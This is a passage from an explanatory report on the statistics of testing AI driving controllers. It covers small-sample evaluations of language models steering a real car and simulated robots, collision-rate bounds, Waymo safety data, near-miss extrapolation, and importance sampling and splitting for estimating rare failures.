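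Delay and the car's speed control also contributed. In Grok's second attempt, the car rolled 7.4 metres between the latest camera frame and Grok's last command. In Sol's third attempt, the car reached 2.8 metres per second after Sol requested 1, because the speed control overshoots when the car starts from a standstill. The prompt also stated that a 90-degree turn at full steering takes about 60 seconds at 1 metre per second, but the measured turning radius implies about 25 seconds.

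After each failure, the researchers asked the model what had gone wrong. The answers were mostly accurate, but two of the models didn't drive better afterwards. Sol correctly identified its mistake about the colours and wrote that it would follow the cone line as the left edge of the lane. It then sent two commands to drive straight on and ended at 6% again. Grok wrote that it should replace each command several seconds before it expired, but in its next attempt every command expired before the next one arrived.

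Fable and Astra did change their driving. In its third attempt, Fable kept the diagonal cones on its left and sent four full-left steering commands. Astra had proposed moving at 0.5 to 0.8 metres per second near bends. It stayed within that range throughout its second attempt and looked through the camera 33 times instead of 13.

One conversation per model isn't enough to establish that Astra learned from its first attempt, though it looks that way. Astra might have finished on its second attempt without any reflection, because its driving varies. To find out, testers would have to compare many second attempts that follow a reflection with many attempts in fresh conversations. Sol's identical scores are just as hard to interpret, because Sol may always fail at the first turn, or a misreading from its first attempt may have stayed in the conversation and spoiled the next two.

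Each model's attempts shared a conversation, so they count as one independent trial, as Ramabadran and colleagues acknowledge. Astra succeeded in its one trial, which gives a Wilson interval of 21% to 100% for its chance of finishing within three attempts. Each of the other models failed, which gives an interval of 0% to 79%. These ranges are rough because no formula works well with a single observation.

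The results therefore can't rank the models. If all four had the same 25% chance of finishing, there would be a 42% chance that exactly one finished. The progress figures do favour Astra, which also went furthest on the first attempt, but nobody knows how much progress varies from one conversation to the next. Astra's first score also depends heavily on how far from the centre the car is allowed to go. The car swung up to 5.4 metres wide before recovering, and with a limit of three metres instead of four, its progress would have been 17% instead of 49%. The models also ran in different agent software, each with its own prompts and delays, so even a reliable ranking would compare whole controllers, not just the models.

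Samples are this small partly because robot tests are expensive. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* points out that they need either large-scale simulation or real hardware, and that someone has to reset the scene after each run. Here, the people, the car and the car park were presumably harder to arrange than the model. The model fees for all eleven attempts, including the reflections, came to $15.40 at list prices, and the driving lasted less than 19 minutes in total.

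### What one success proves

Even a small test can be informative, because a single success can be strong evidence of capability. In its successful attempt, Astra sent 24 commands to steer a car through 127 metres of cones. One bad turn could have ended the attempt, so Astra is very unlikely to have succeeded by luck. Its success shows that a general-purpose model can drive a real car around such a course, even if many other models fail. Likewise, a single success may be enough for an evaluator to conclude that a model has a dangerous ability.

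The defence doesn't work for claims about how often the model succeeds. If Astra had only a 5% chance of finishing within three attempts, one trial in twenty would still succeed on average, so the result rules out only very low rates. Even that conclusion requires that the testers planned the trial in advance and would have reported a failure. If they had run twenty trials and shown only the best one, a controller with a 5% success rate would have produced at least one success 64% of the time.

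A success also shows only that a model can do the task under similar conditions. When Astra succeeded, it already had information about the first half of the course from its failed attempt, never exceeded 1.6 metres per second, and had a person ready to brake. A failure is weaker evidence than a success, because Sol might finish the same course with another prompt or in another conversation.

### AA-Robotics-Sim: a hundred runs per model

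A larger test would seem to solve the problem. In AA-Robotics-Sim, the simulated humanoid test by Artificial Analysis, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 runs, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. If all the runs were independent, the gaps would look like this, where the p-value is the chance of a gap at least as large between two equally good models:

| Comparison | Gap (points) | 95% interval for the gap | p-value |
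|---|---|---|---|
| Astra and Fable | 18 | 4 to 32 | 0.011 |
| Astra and Sol | 20 | 6 to 34 | 0.005 |
| Fable and Sol | 2 | −12 to 16 | 0.77 |

Astra's lead would exceed sampling noise, though it could be as small as four points. Fable's lead over Sol would be within the noise, and detecting it reliably would take about 9,600 runs per model if the true rates were 43% and 41%. Overlapping intervals don't prove that two controllers are equally good. Astra's interval, 51% to 70%, slightly overlaps Fable's, 34% to 53%, even though the difference between the two models' rates is statistically significant.

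All ten runs of a task started with the notes from one practice session, so they aren't independent. Another session might have produced better or worse notes, and nobody can tell how much that would have changed the score.

Statisticians describe this with the correlation ρ between the outcomes of two runs that share the same notes, beyond what the difficulty of the task explains. With m runs per session, the variance of the average is larger than for independent runs by a factor of

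1 + (m − 1)ρ

With ten runs per session, a correlation of just 0.08 between runs in the same session raises the variance by 72%, so 100 runs are worth about 58 independent ones. This pushes the p-value for Astra and Fable above 0.05. The estimate is rough, because the basic formula also ignores that some tasks are so easy or so hard for a model that their results barely vary, which makes the totals steadier.

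More scored runs wouldn't fix the problem. Suppose a model averages a 60% success rate on each of ten tasks, but the quality of its notes makes the rate on each task vary with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points.

| Design for each task | Standard deviation of the overall score |
|---|---|
| 10 independent runs, if notes had no effect | 4.9 points |
| 1 practice session, 10 runs | 7.7 points |
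| 1 practice session, unlimited runs | 6.3 points |
| 5 practice sessions, 2 runs each | 5.3 points |

Five sessions with two runs each would therefore give better evidence than one session with any number of runs, though they require five times as much practice. Je-Gal and colleagues show how to count such trials. They repeated the whole process ten times, from the task description to the trained robot, and tested each trained robot in 20 episodes. They counted those 20 episodes as a single trial, which the robot passed if it succeeded in at least 16.

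### The same method, twice

The size of this hidden variation is usually unknown, but a driving experiment revealed it by accident. In *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) trained small neural networks, not language models, to drive by trial and error in the simulator MetaDrive. CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a text, scored images of the road during training and added a bonus to the reward, but it took no part in the driving.

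The researchers trained one set of policies for their main results and another to test an adjustment to the bonus. They later found that the adjustment had never taken effect in MetaDrive, so they had trained the same method twice. They tested every policy in 50 episodes and counted an episode as a catastrophe when its safety cost, which comes from collisions, exceeded four times the permitted budget.

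| Difficulty | First set (number of policies) | Second set (number of policies) | Range across single policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 32.7% (3) | 25.2% (5) | 8% to 50% |
| Medium | 28.0% (5) | 21.2% (5) | 6% to 44% |
| Hard | 19.4% (10) | 27.6% (5) | 0% to 48% |

The overall rates moved by 7 to 8 percentage points although the method hadn't changed, and the rates for single policies, which differed in their random seed, ranged from 0% to 50%. Reusing a seed didn't make the results repeatable either, since the two sets differed by 11.5 points on the four Hard seeds they shared.

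Most of the variation in the rates comes from differences between policies. With 50 episodes per policy, chance alone would give the rates on Hard a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points, but the actual figure was 13. A tester who treated all 750 Hard episodes as independent would calculate a p-value of 0.011 for the difference between the two sets, the same as for Astra's lead over Fable, and conclude that one method was safer. Comparing whole policies, as Tetteh and Fleming did, gives a p-value of 0.29.

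The experiment's main result was a 12.2-point reduction in catastrophes on Hard compared with training without CLIP, which isn't much larger than the change between two identical sets. The interval across ten policies per method runs from 3.2 to 21.8 points, so the result is still fairly good evidence of some reduction, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

These figures can't be applied directly to Astra or Fable, because nobody retrains a language model between test runs. The closest equivalent is a new practice session, which gives the same model different notes and so creates a different controller. It is still unclear whether notes matter as much as training seeds, but repeated sessions would answer that.

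### How small samples mislead

The most visible problem is reporting a model's best score from several attempts. The DrivingBench website by Ramabadran and colleagues can rank models by their best attempt or by their first. The order is the same either way, but Fable scores 45% on its best attempt and 9% on its first. A controller that succeeds in half of its attempts will succeed at least once in three independent attempts 87.5% of the time. A best score is useful to someone who can retry freely, such as a programmer with a simulator, but a passenger needs the first attempt to work.

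Scoring a controller by the best of several runs also rewards erratic driving. Suppose two controllers both average 40% progress, one with a standard deviation of 5 points and the other with 20. The best of three runs averages about 44% for the steady controller and 57% for the erratic one, although a passenger would probably prefer the steady one.

Choosing a favourable seed can reverse a result. On MetaDrive's Hard setting, CLIP cut catastrophes from 60% to 18% with training seed 456 but raised them from 14% to 40% with seed 789. A team can select seeds without meaning to if it reruns disappointing experiments but not pleasing ones.

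Stopping an experiment as soon as one controller looks better has a similar effect. If testers check for significance five times during an experiment and stop as soon as the p-value falls below 0.05, they will declare a winner between two equal controllers about 14% of the time instead of 5%. With ten checks, the rate is about 19%. Sequential tests correct for this, but only if the testers choose one before the experiment starts.

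DrivingBench has a mild version of the same problem because a trial ends at the first success, so Astra never had a third attempt in which it might have failed. A controller with a 50% chance of success on each attempt will appear to succeed 67% of the time, on average, if testers calculate a success rate for each trial and then average those rates. Counting each trial as a single success or failure avoids this error.

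When a test compares many models, one is likely to come out ahead by luck. Artificial Analysis tested nine. If nine equally good models each succeeded half of the time, 100 independent runs per model would still produce an average gap of about 15 percentage points between the best and the worst. Nine models also form 36 pairs, so at a threshold of 0.05, about two pairs would differ "significantly" by chance. The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of pairs, which gives 0.0014. Astra's leads over Fable and Sol are not significant at that threshold, even before allowing for shared notes. This correction is strict, and a tester who had planned only those two comparisons could use a threshold of 0.025, at which both leads would be significant.

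The same thing happens when developers compare versions of one controller. Guo and colleagues chose how many recent traffic frames to show the model by trying one, three and five on 15 simulated scenes. The model succeeded in 12 scenes (80.0%) with three frames and 11 (73.3%) with one. Three frames may well be the right choice, since recent frames show how other cars are moving, but a difference of one scene adds almost no evidence for it.

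Claude Opus 5.5 scored 76.28% in total on RoboColiseum, a simulated robot test, and GPT-6 Astra scored 75.99%. 华尔街见闻's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* presented this as an upset. If these were plain success rates, it would take about 340,000 independent runs per model to tell them apart.

The same article reports that a robot put a block into a box in all four layouts when the model had a history of its earlier actions, but in only two of four without it. If history had no effect and the two failures were distributed at random among the eight runs, both would fall in the same group 43% of the time. How the runs failed is better evidence than the number of failures. In both, the robot picked up the block and then kept repeating the same unsuccessful movement, as one would expect from a controller with no record of what it had already tried.

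## Collision rates when few or no crashes are seen

A good controller may complete a test without a collision. Its measured collision rate is then 0%, which is hard to believe as the true rate for any vehicle in real traffic. The test also provides no direct evidence of how severe the first collision will be.

### Rare collisions and harmful ones

The "tail" of collisions can mean either that collisions are rare or that a few severe collisions cause most of the harm (the severity tail). A controller may look good by one meaning and bad by the other.

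Suppose two cars each complete 1,000 runs and collide in 20 of them. Car A always hits at 5 km/h. Car B hits at 3 km/h in 19 runs and at 43 km/h in one. Impact energy grows with the square of speed, so the totals differ a lot:

| | Car A | Car B |
|---|---|---|
| Collision rate | 2% | 2% |
| Average impact speed | 5 km/h | 5 km/h |
| Total impact energy (car A = 1) | 1 | 4 |
| Share of energy from the worst collision | 5% | 92% |

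Only car B is likely to kill a pedestrian, but neither the collision rate nor the average impact speed shows this. A tester who ran car B 100 times instead of 1,000 would have a 90% chance of missing the severe crash.

### What a clean record rules out

If a controller has collision rate p and the runs are independent, the chance of n runs without a collision is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester can rule out every value of p that would produce such a record less than 5% of the time. The highest value that remains solves

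(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is the one-sided 95% upper limit. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so the limit is close to 3/n, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three.

| Runs without a collision | Upper limit | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.03% |

The limit isn't an estimate. A hundred clean runs are compatible with a collision rate of 2.9% and also with one in a million.

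The limit still holds if some scenarios are harder than others, because uneven difficulty makes a test with no collisions less likely at the same average collision rate. But it applies to the average over the scenarios tested, not to scenarios the testers left out. It also holds only if nobody intervened, so it doesn't apply to the Corolla test, where a safety driver braked before the car could hit anything.

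### 275 million miles

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the research organisation RAND applied the same formula to self-driving cars, counting miles instead of runs. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

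That figure assumes a perfect record. To estimate such a low death rate to within 20%, testers would need to observe about (1.96/0.2)² = 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years with the same hundred cars. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so the equivalent claim about injuries would require about 4 million injury-free miles. Google's fleet drove about 1.3 million miles autonomously between 2009 and 2015. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers couldn't use fatal crash rates from test-driving to prove safety before release.

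That project became Waymo, and its fleet has since grown enormously. Waymo (2026) counted more than 220 million driverless miles by the end of March 2026, and Waymo counted 271.3 million by the end of June. At about 50 million miles a quarter, the fleet would cover RAND's 275 million in roughly 16 months. Waymo compares its crashes with a benchmark for human drivers in the same areas:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
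|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

Even this record includes few serious crashes. Waymo reports 55 fewer than the benchmark predicts, which implies about three instead of 58. A count of three has a 95% interval of 0.6 to 8.8, so the true reduction could be from about 85% to 99%, even if the benchmark is exact.

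Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths because it has too few miles for a statistically significant result. The 2013 national rate predicts three deaths over 271 million miles. By RAND's formula, even no deaths over that distance would narrowly miss the 95% standard, and a single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Waymo's comparisons count crashes regardless of who caused them, so that death need not be the controller's fault. In August 2026, a man in Dallas died after a car struck him and caused him to hit a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News's *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026). A reporter for Understanding AI read the reports on 78 Waymo crashes with an injury or an airbag deployment and found that many involved serious mistakes by other drivers (*Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*).

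Waymo chose the methods for its own comparison, but the comparison uses public crash reports and other researchers can repeat it. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body, also found a large reduction. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, counting only crashes that people would normally report to the police. Smart Cities Dive gives the rates for 2021 to 2024 as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

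Waymo's record shows how much driving is needed to support a claim about rare harm, but it isn't evidence about general-purpose language models, because Waymo's driving system is purpose-built. Waymo gathered most of these miles while carrying passengers, after judging the cars safe enough by other means, and the total combines many software versions. If a provider replaces its model every few months, no single version is likely to build up a comparable record.

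### Two cars, one lane

One test of language models had enough runs for an absence of collisions to be some evidence of a low collision rate. In *General-purpose LLMs as Models of Human Driver Behavior* (2026), Mohammad, Mooi and Zgonnikov had two simulated cars approach a point where their lanes merged. Neither car had right of way, and each driver controlled only acceleration and braking. If both cars kept their speed, they would collide. The eleven conditions differed in the cars' starting speeds and in which car was due to arrive first.

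OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025, each drove ten trials per condition, with a separate copy of the same model controlling each of the two cars. Once a second, each copy received the speeds and distances, two seconds of history and its own previous plan. It chose whether to merge first or yield, then wrote 20 acceleration values for the next four seconds. The car followed the first second of the plan before the model planned again. The simulator added no delay for thinking, so the collisions came from the models' choices.

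The aim was to find out whether language models can stand in for human drivers in simulated traffic, not to build a self-driving car. The human data came from *Merging in a Coupled Driving Simulator* (Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink, 2023). Each of nine pairs of people drove 11 conditions ten times, for a total of 990 trials. After a collision, they had to wait 20 seconds, which was longer than a trial.

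| | Humans | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials | 990 | 110 | 110 |
| Collisions | 28 | 0 | 28 |
| Collision rate | 2.83% | 0% | 25.45% |
| Average gap at the merge point | 3.85 m | 9.28 m | 3.84 m |
| Trials in which both cars clearly changed speed | 53.0% | 94.5% | 42.7% |

Gemini's collision rate was nine times the humans' rate, and its Wilson interval, 18% to 34%, is far above theirs. Its average gap was almost identical to theirs, but that average covers only the 82 trials without a collision. A tester who looked only at typical merges would have concluded that Gemini drove much like the humans.

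The o3 copies were more cautious. They left a gap more than twice as large as humans did, and both cars usually changed speed when only one needed to. One o3 trial never finished.

### Is o3 safer than a person?

With 0 collisions in 110 trials, the one-sided upper limit on o3's collision rate is 2.7%, just below the human rate of 2.83%, so by this limit o3 beats the humans. A two-sided interval splits the 5% error between its two ends, so its upper end solves (1 − p)¹¹⁰ = 0.025, which gives 3.3%. That is above the human rate, so by this limit o3 might not beat them. A tester who would have reported a difference in either direction should use the two-sided limit, and every tester should choose the limit before seeing the data.

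Both limits treat the human rate as exact, although it comes from only 28 collisions and has an interval of about 2.0% to 4.1%. Fisher's exact test allows for the uncertainty on both sides. If o3 and the humans were equally safe, the 28 collisions would be scattered at random over all 1,100 trials. The chance that every one of them falls among the 990 human trials is

(990/1100) × (989/1099) × … × (963/1073) = 0.0503

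The exact test's two-sided p-value is about 0.10, and even the one-sided version narrowly misses the usual threshold. Another 19 trials without a collision would have brought o3's two-sided upper limit below the human rate, and a single collision in the 110 trials would have raised its one-sided upper limit to 4.2%.

The true uncertainty is larger because the human trials came from only nine pairs and so aren't independent. Each pair drove 110 trials, as many as o3, and the pairs averaged about three collisions each. If some pairs were much more careful than others, some may have matched o3's record.

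The 110 trials also cover only 11 merge conditions. If those were a random sample of all merges, a type in which o3 always crashes could make up 24% of all merges and still have a 5% chance of being absent from the test. The conditions weren't chosen at random, so that limit is only a rough guide.

o3 clearly had a lower collision rate than Gemini in this task. It may plausibly have had a lower rate than these people too, but this isn't established. Neither comparison applies to real roads, where drivers crash in far fewer than one in 35 merges.

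### Removing parts of the prompt

Mohammad and colleagues then removed one part of the prompt at a time. They report 55 trials per version in the text, but published rates such as 0.91% are possible only with 110 trials. The counts below are calculated from those rates.

| Part removed | o3 collisions in 110 | Gemini collisions in 110 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 28 |
| History of both cars | 3 | 42 |
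| Previous plan | 3 | 18 |
| Instruction to avoid collisions | 4 | 34 |
| Instruction to act like a human | 2 | 16 |
| Instruction to keep a distance | 1 | 29 |
| Instruction to reassess regularly | 1 | 30 |
| Choice of who goes first | 1 | 42 |

o3's lack of collisions in the 110 trials with the original prompt may have been luck, even though it collided at least once with each of the seven changed versions. If the wording made no difference to o3, all 15 collisions would still have fallen outside the original trials about 13% of the time. Pooling all eight versions gives a collision rate of 1.7%, which is more believable for o3 than zero, though it assumes that the versions are equally safe.

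The prompt clearly matters for Gemini. If all eight versions were equally safe, differences this large would occur by chance in only about one in 10,000 experiments. It is much harder to tell which parts of the prompt matter. The biggest changes from the original, up to 42 and down to 16, each have a p-value of about 0.04, which isn't convincing after seven comparisons.

Including the previous plan in the prompt is supposed to keep a controller from reversing its decision in front of an obstacle. Gemini had fewer collisions without the plan and o3 had more, but both differences are small enough to be chance. A team that adds the plan therefore can't assume it helps, and has to test it with the model it will use.

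### Measuring how bad a collision is

The merging simulator counted a collision whenever the distance between the cars' centres fell below one car length, and ended the trial at that point. Any of Gemini's 28 collisions could therefore have been minor or severe.

Impact speed is the simplest measure of severity and works well for pedestrians, since a person is much lighter than a car. In January 2026, a Waymo in Santa Monica hit a child who had run into the road. According to the company's account in Semafor's *Waymo strikes child in first reported human accident* (2026), the car had slowed from 17 miles per hour to under 6 before contact. Waymo used a computer model to estimate that a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 miles per hour, as Autonomous Vehicle International reported. Either impact would count as one collision, but the human driver's would have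 had more than five times the energy. The estimate needs an outside check because Waymo made it about its own crash. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, records minor injuries and has not yet determined the cause.

For crashes between vehicles, change of velocity (delta-V) predicts injury better, because people inside are hurt by how abruptly their own vehicle speeds up or slows down. If two vehicles of masses m₁ and m₂ meet at closing speed v and stay together, the first changes velocity by

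Δv₁ = v × m₂/(m₁ + m₂)

A raw collision count gives a fatal crash the same weight as one that barely changes either vehicle's velocity. In 41% of Waymo's reported crashes, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists, both vehicles changed velocity by less than 1 mile per hour. By comparison, when a 1.5-tonne car hits an identical parked car at 40 km/h, each car's velocity changes by 20 km/h. If a 15-tonne truck hits the parked car at the same speed, the car's velocity changes by 36 km/h and the truck's by less than 4 km/h.

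### The worst five runs

Testers can summarize how severe the worst runs are by giving each run a score, such as its impact speed or zero if nothing happened, and averaging the worst 5% of runs. Financial analysts use the same measure for large losses and call it conditional value at risk. It distinguishes car A from car B, but in a test of 100 runs it is an average of only five scores.

Suppose a controller hits something at 5 km/h in 4% of runs and at 45 km/h in 1%. The true mean of its worst 5% is (4 × 5 + 45)/5 = 13 km/h. In a test of 100 runs, the result depends almost entirely on how many of the severe collisions turn up:

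| Severe collisions in 100 runs | Chance | Mean of the worst five runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 0 to 5 km/h |
| 1 | 37% | 9 to 13 km/h |
| 2 | 18% | 18 to 21 km/h |
| 3 or more | 8% | 27 km/h or more |

The same controller could therefore appear harmless in one test and terrible in the next. With 10,000 runs, the mean would be based on 500 runs, and its standard deviation would fall to about 0.8 km/h. With only 100 runs, listing the five impact speeds is more useful than reporting only the mean, because readers can see whether one crash produced the whole score.

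### Estimating crashes from near misses

Near misses are much more common than crashes, so a test without a crash may still contain useful data. Researchers usually measure near misses by time to collision, which is the gap between two road users divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. A car 20 metres behind another and gaining at 5 metres per second has a time to collision of 4 seconds. When paths cross, researchers often use post-encroachment time, which is the time between one vehicle leaving a spot and another reaching it.

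Researchers can use extreme-value theory to extrapolate from near misses to crashes. *Road safety of passing maneuvers* (2018) describes an early use by Songchitruksa and Tarko, who in 2006 linked post-encroachment times at urban junctions to right-angle crashes. They estimated the chance of a crash from the spread of the near misses, without crash records. Older methods assumed a fixed number of crashes per near miss.

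*Advances and Applications of Computer Vision Techniques in Vehicle Trajectory Generation* (2023) covers two versions of extreme value analysis. Analysts can divide the observations into equal blocks, such as hours, and keep the most extreme value from each, or they can keep every value beyond a threshold, which usually wastes less data. *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* (2026) applies the threshold version to near misses at simulated junctions. It reverses the sign of the time to collision, so that larger values are more dangerous and a crash occurs at zero.

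Beyond a sufficiently high threshold, the values approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution. If Y is the amount by which a near miss passes the threshold, then

P(Y > y) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

where σ sets the typical size of Y, and the shape parameter ξ sets how quickly very large values become rare. At ξ = 0 the formula becomes exp(−y/σ). With a negative ξ, there is a hard limit that no value can pass.

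Suppose a controller completes 1,000 runs without a crash, but in 50 of them the time to collision falls below 2 seconds. Those are the near misses, and one becomes a crash if it passes the threshold by the full 2 seconds. The crash rate is the share of runs with a near miss, 5%, multiplied by P(Y > 2). With σ = 0.5 seconds, it depends heavily on the shape:

| Shape ξ | Chance that a near miss is a crash | Estimated crash rate |
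|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | 0 | Never |
| −0.2 | 0.03% | 1 in 62,500 runs |
| 0 | 1.8% | 1 in 1,100 runs |
| 0.2 | 5.3% | 1 in 380 runs |

Fifty near misses are too few to show which row is right, because the estimate of ξ has a standard error of about 0.14 and all four values lie within two standard errors of zero. The most pessimistic row, 0.26%, is close to the 0.30% limit that the tester already had from 1,000 clean runs. The method starts to add useful information when there are hundreds of near misses. Testers could collect more cases by raising the threshold from 2 seconds to 4, but many of the extra ones would be ordinary driving, which the formula may not fit.

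### Crashes that come without warning

*Road safety of passing maneuvers* states the central assumption of extreme-value methods, that the process behind the data is smooth enough to extrapolate to levels nobody has observed. This is reasonable for a driver who sometimes leaves slightly too little room and occasionally much too little. A language model may fail differently. It might pass pedestrians with two metres to spare in 999 runs, then mistake a pedestrian for a shadow in the next run and drive straight on. The clearances in the first 999 runs would not help predict that crash.

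For example, a smooth analysis might put the crash rate at 1 in 62,500. If the model also misreads a scene once in 1,000 runs and half of those misreadings end in a crash, the true rate is about 1 in 1,940, or about 32 times higher. A test of 1,000 runs would have a 37% chance of containing no misreadings.

The merging results fit this worry. The version of o3 without its previous plan left the largest average gap of any version, 10.6 metres, but still had three collisions. But these averages are weak evidence, because an extreme-value analysis uses the smallest gaps. Mohammad and colleagues have released their simulated data, so someone could fit an extreme-value model to each version's near misses and check whether it predicts the collisions.

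Testers can probably detect many misreadings even without a crash. If a model overlooks a pedestrian in one frame and notices them in the next, the car brakes late and the run contains a near miss. Near misses work poorly for detecting errors that last, such as GPT-5.6 Sol's mistake about the cone colours, which it did not correct in any later frame. In a simulator, testers can also compare the model's description of each scene with what is there and count the errors, including harmless ones on an empty road.

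*Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) points out that dangerous moments in common datasets of real driving almost always end safely, partly because drivers and safety operators step in. The paper tested world models, which are neural networks that predict how a scene will develop, on footage from just before real crashes. Models trained on ordinary logs often predicted no collision. An extreme-value estimate from supervised driving has a similar weakness, because each near miss reflects the supervisor's braking as well as the controller's.

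Near misses are therefore most useful for estimating the rate of crashes that develop as safety margins shrink, such as those caused by a slow response to a braking car. The upper limit on the collision rate calculated from collision-free runs also covers crashes caused by sudden misreadings, since it doesn't depend on how crashes happen. But bringing that limit down to one in a million takes about three million collision-free runs.

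## How to estimate rare failures with fewer runs

A tester who can't do millions of runs can select runs that are more likely to fail, then correct the estimate for that selection. Engineers have long used such methods to estimate the failure rates of power systems, aircraft and financial portfolios. These methods only partly suit language models, because a model can fail through randomness in its decisions as well as through an unusual scene.

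### What plain repetition costs

If a controller fails with probability p in each of N independent runs, the measured failure rate has a relative error (its standard deviation divided by p) of

√[(1 − p)/(pN)] ≈ 1/√(pN)

If each run fails with probability p, a tester can expect pN failures in N runs. The precision of the estimated failure rate depends on the number of failures. Its relative error is about 100% with one expected failure and 10% with a hundred.

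*Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested a small neural network that walked a simulated four-legged robot over bumps and dips. The robot fell, hit something hard, got stuck or ran out of time in about 3.6 of every 10,000 runs, or about one in 2,800. Estimating that rate with 10% precision takes about 280,000 runs. A simulator can run a small network that many times, but a language model is much more expensive. The model fees in the Corolla test averaged $1.40 per attempt, so 280,000 attempts would cost about $390,000.

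### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes failures more common in the test and then corrects the result. Suppose that on 1% of a delivery robot's trips, someone steps out from behind a parked van. The controller fails on 5% of those trips and never on the others, so its true failure rate is 5 in 10,000.

The tester first writes down how often each kind of trip occurs in real use, here 1% with the van and 99% without it. The tester then chooses different shares for the test, say half and half, and makes 2,000 runs. About 1,000 of them include the van, and about 50 of those fail. Trips with the van are 50 times as common in the test as in real use, so each failure counts as a fiftieth of a failure. The 50 failures add up to 1, and dividing by 2,000 runs gives 5 in 10,000, the true rate.

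In general, if scenario s has probability P(s) in real use and Q(s) in the test, the estimate is

p̂ = (1/N) Σ w(sᵢ) fᵢ, with w(s) = P(s)/Q(s)

where fᵢ is 1 if run i failed and 0 if it didn't. The relative error in the example is about 14%, which would take about 100,000 plain runs.

Testers rarely know in advance which scenarios are hard. He et al. trained a small network on earlier runs to score how risky each of 10,000 possible bumps and dips was for the robot at that moment. The test favoured high-scoring ones but kept a small chance of choosing any of the 10,000. The original controller failed at least 681 times in 119,920 runs, while the same number of plain runs would produce 43 failures on average.

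### Missed failures and dominant weights

More failures don't guarantee a better estimate, because some failures count for much more than others. Suppose the delivery robot also fails on one in 10,000 ordinary trips, which raises its true failure rate to 6 in 10,000. Ordinary trips make up 99% of real use but only half of the test, so each failure on one has a weight of 1.98. In about 90% of such tests, no ordinary trip fails and the estimate stays near 5 in 10,000. In most of the others, a single ordinary failure raises it to about 15 in 10,000, because that failure outweighs all 50 failures involving the van combined. Importance sampling is now only as precise as a plain test with three times as many runs, down from about 50 times as many.

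Leaving out ordinary trips altogether would be worse, because the estimate would stay close to 5 in 10,000 no matter how often the robot failed on them, and nobody could detect the error from the data.

Testers often check for dominant weights with the effective sample size, (Σwᵢ)²/Σwᵢ², which equals the number of trials when all weights are equal. He and colleagues also tested a real robot arm that had to put a banana on a plate, and their 50 weighted trials had an effective sample size of only 12.4. They estimated the original controller's failure rate at 11%, with an interval from 6% to 17%.

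A low effective sample size is a warning, but it doesn't measure the error directly, since a large weight on a successful run adds nothing to the estimate. The arm's interval is narrower than the 5% to 23% that 50 plain trials would give at the same failure rate. But He and colleagues computed the interval by resampling the same 50 trials, so it doesn't account for any heavily weighted failure that didn't occur in them.

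### Guarantees for a limited number of runs

Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, derived an upper limit on the failure rate that holds for any number of runs. They draw a share α of the runs from a region where they expect failures and the rest from the scenarios of normal use. This mixture keeps every weight below W = 1/(1 − α). With a probability of at least 1 − β, the true failure rate p then satisfies

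p ≤ p̂ + √[2V ln(2/β)/N] + 7W ln(2/β)/[3(N − 1)]

where V is the sample variance of the weighted outcomes.

They tested the limit on a simulated car that must brake behind another, and on a simulated drone that must stay within a range of heights. For the car, as the number of runs N grew, the gap between the limit and the true failure rate shrank roughly in proportion to 1/N, compared with 1/√N for plain runs. The drone's true failure rate was about 1.37%, and a million runs gave a limit of 1.38%, compared with 1.43% from plain runs. The region where they expected failures left out some of the drone's actual failures, but the limit remained valid because most runs came from normal use.

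The last term of the formula makes the guarantee weak in small tests. For the delivery robot that fails only when someone steps out from behind the van, the 95% limit after 2,000 runs, half of them with the van, would be about 0.92%, or 18 times the true rate. A plain test of the same size with one failure would give 0.24%. The weighted limit becomes tighter than the plain one only after about 300,000 runs. With a language model, testers will usually have to use the estimate without this guarantee.

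### Splitting

Importance sampling changes which scenarios a test starts from, while splitting saves a run when it becomes dangerous and restarts many copies from that moment. Suppose a tester sets three levels of danger for a simulated car: less than 4 seconds from a collision, less than 2 seconds, and the collision itself. In the first 1,000 runs, about 70 (7%) come within 4 seconds, and the simulator saves each one at that moment. The tester then starts 1,000 new runs from the saved moments, about 14 from each, and about 70 come within 2 seconds. The simulator saves those too, and the tester starts a final 1,000 runs from them, of which about 70 collide.

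The estimated collision rate is the product of the three shares, 0.07³, or about one in 2,900. If the copies behave independently, its relative error is

√[3 × 0.93/(0.07 × 1,000)] ≈ 20%

Without splitting, the same 3,000 runs would produce one collision on average, and the estimate would have an error of about 100%. Matching the 20% error achieved with splitting would take about 73,000 runs without it. The later stages of splitting also take less time because they start partway through a run.

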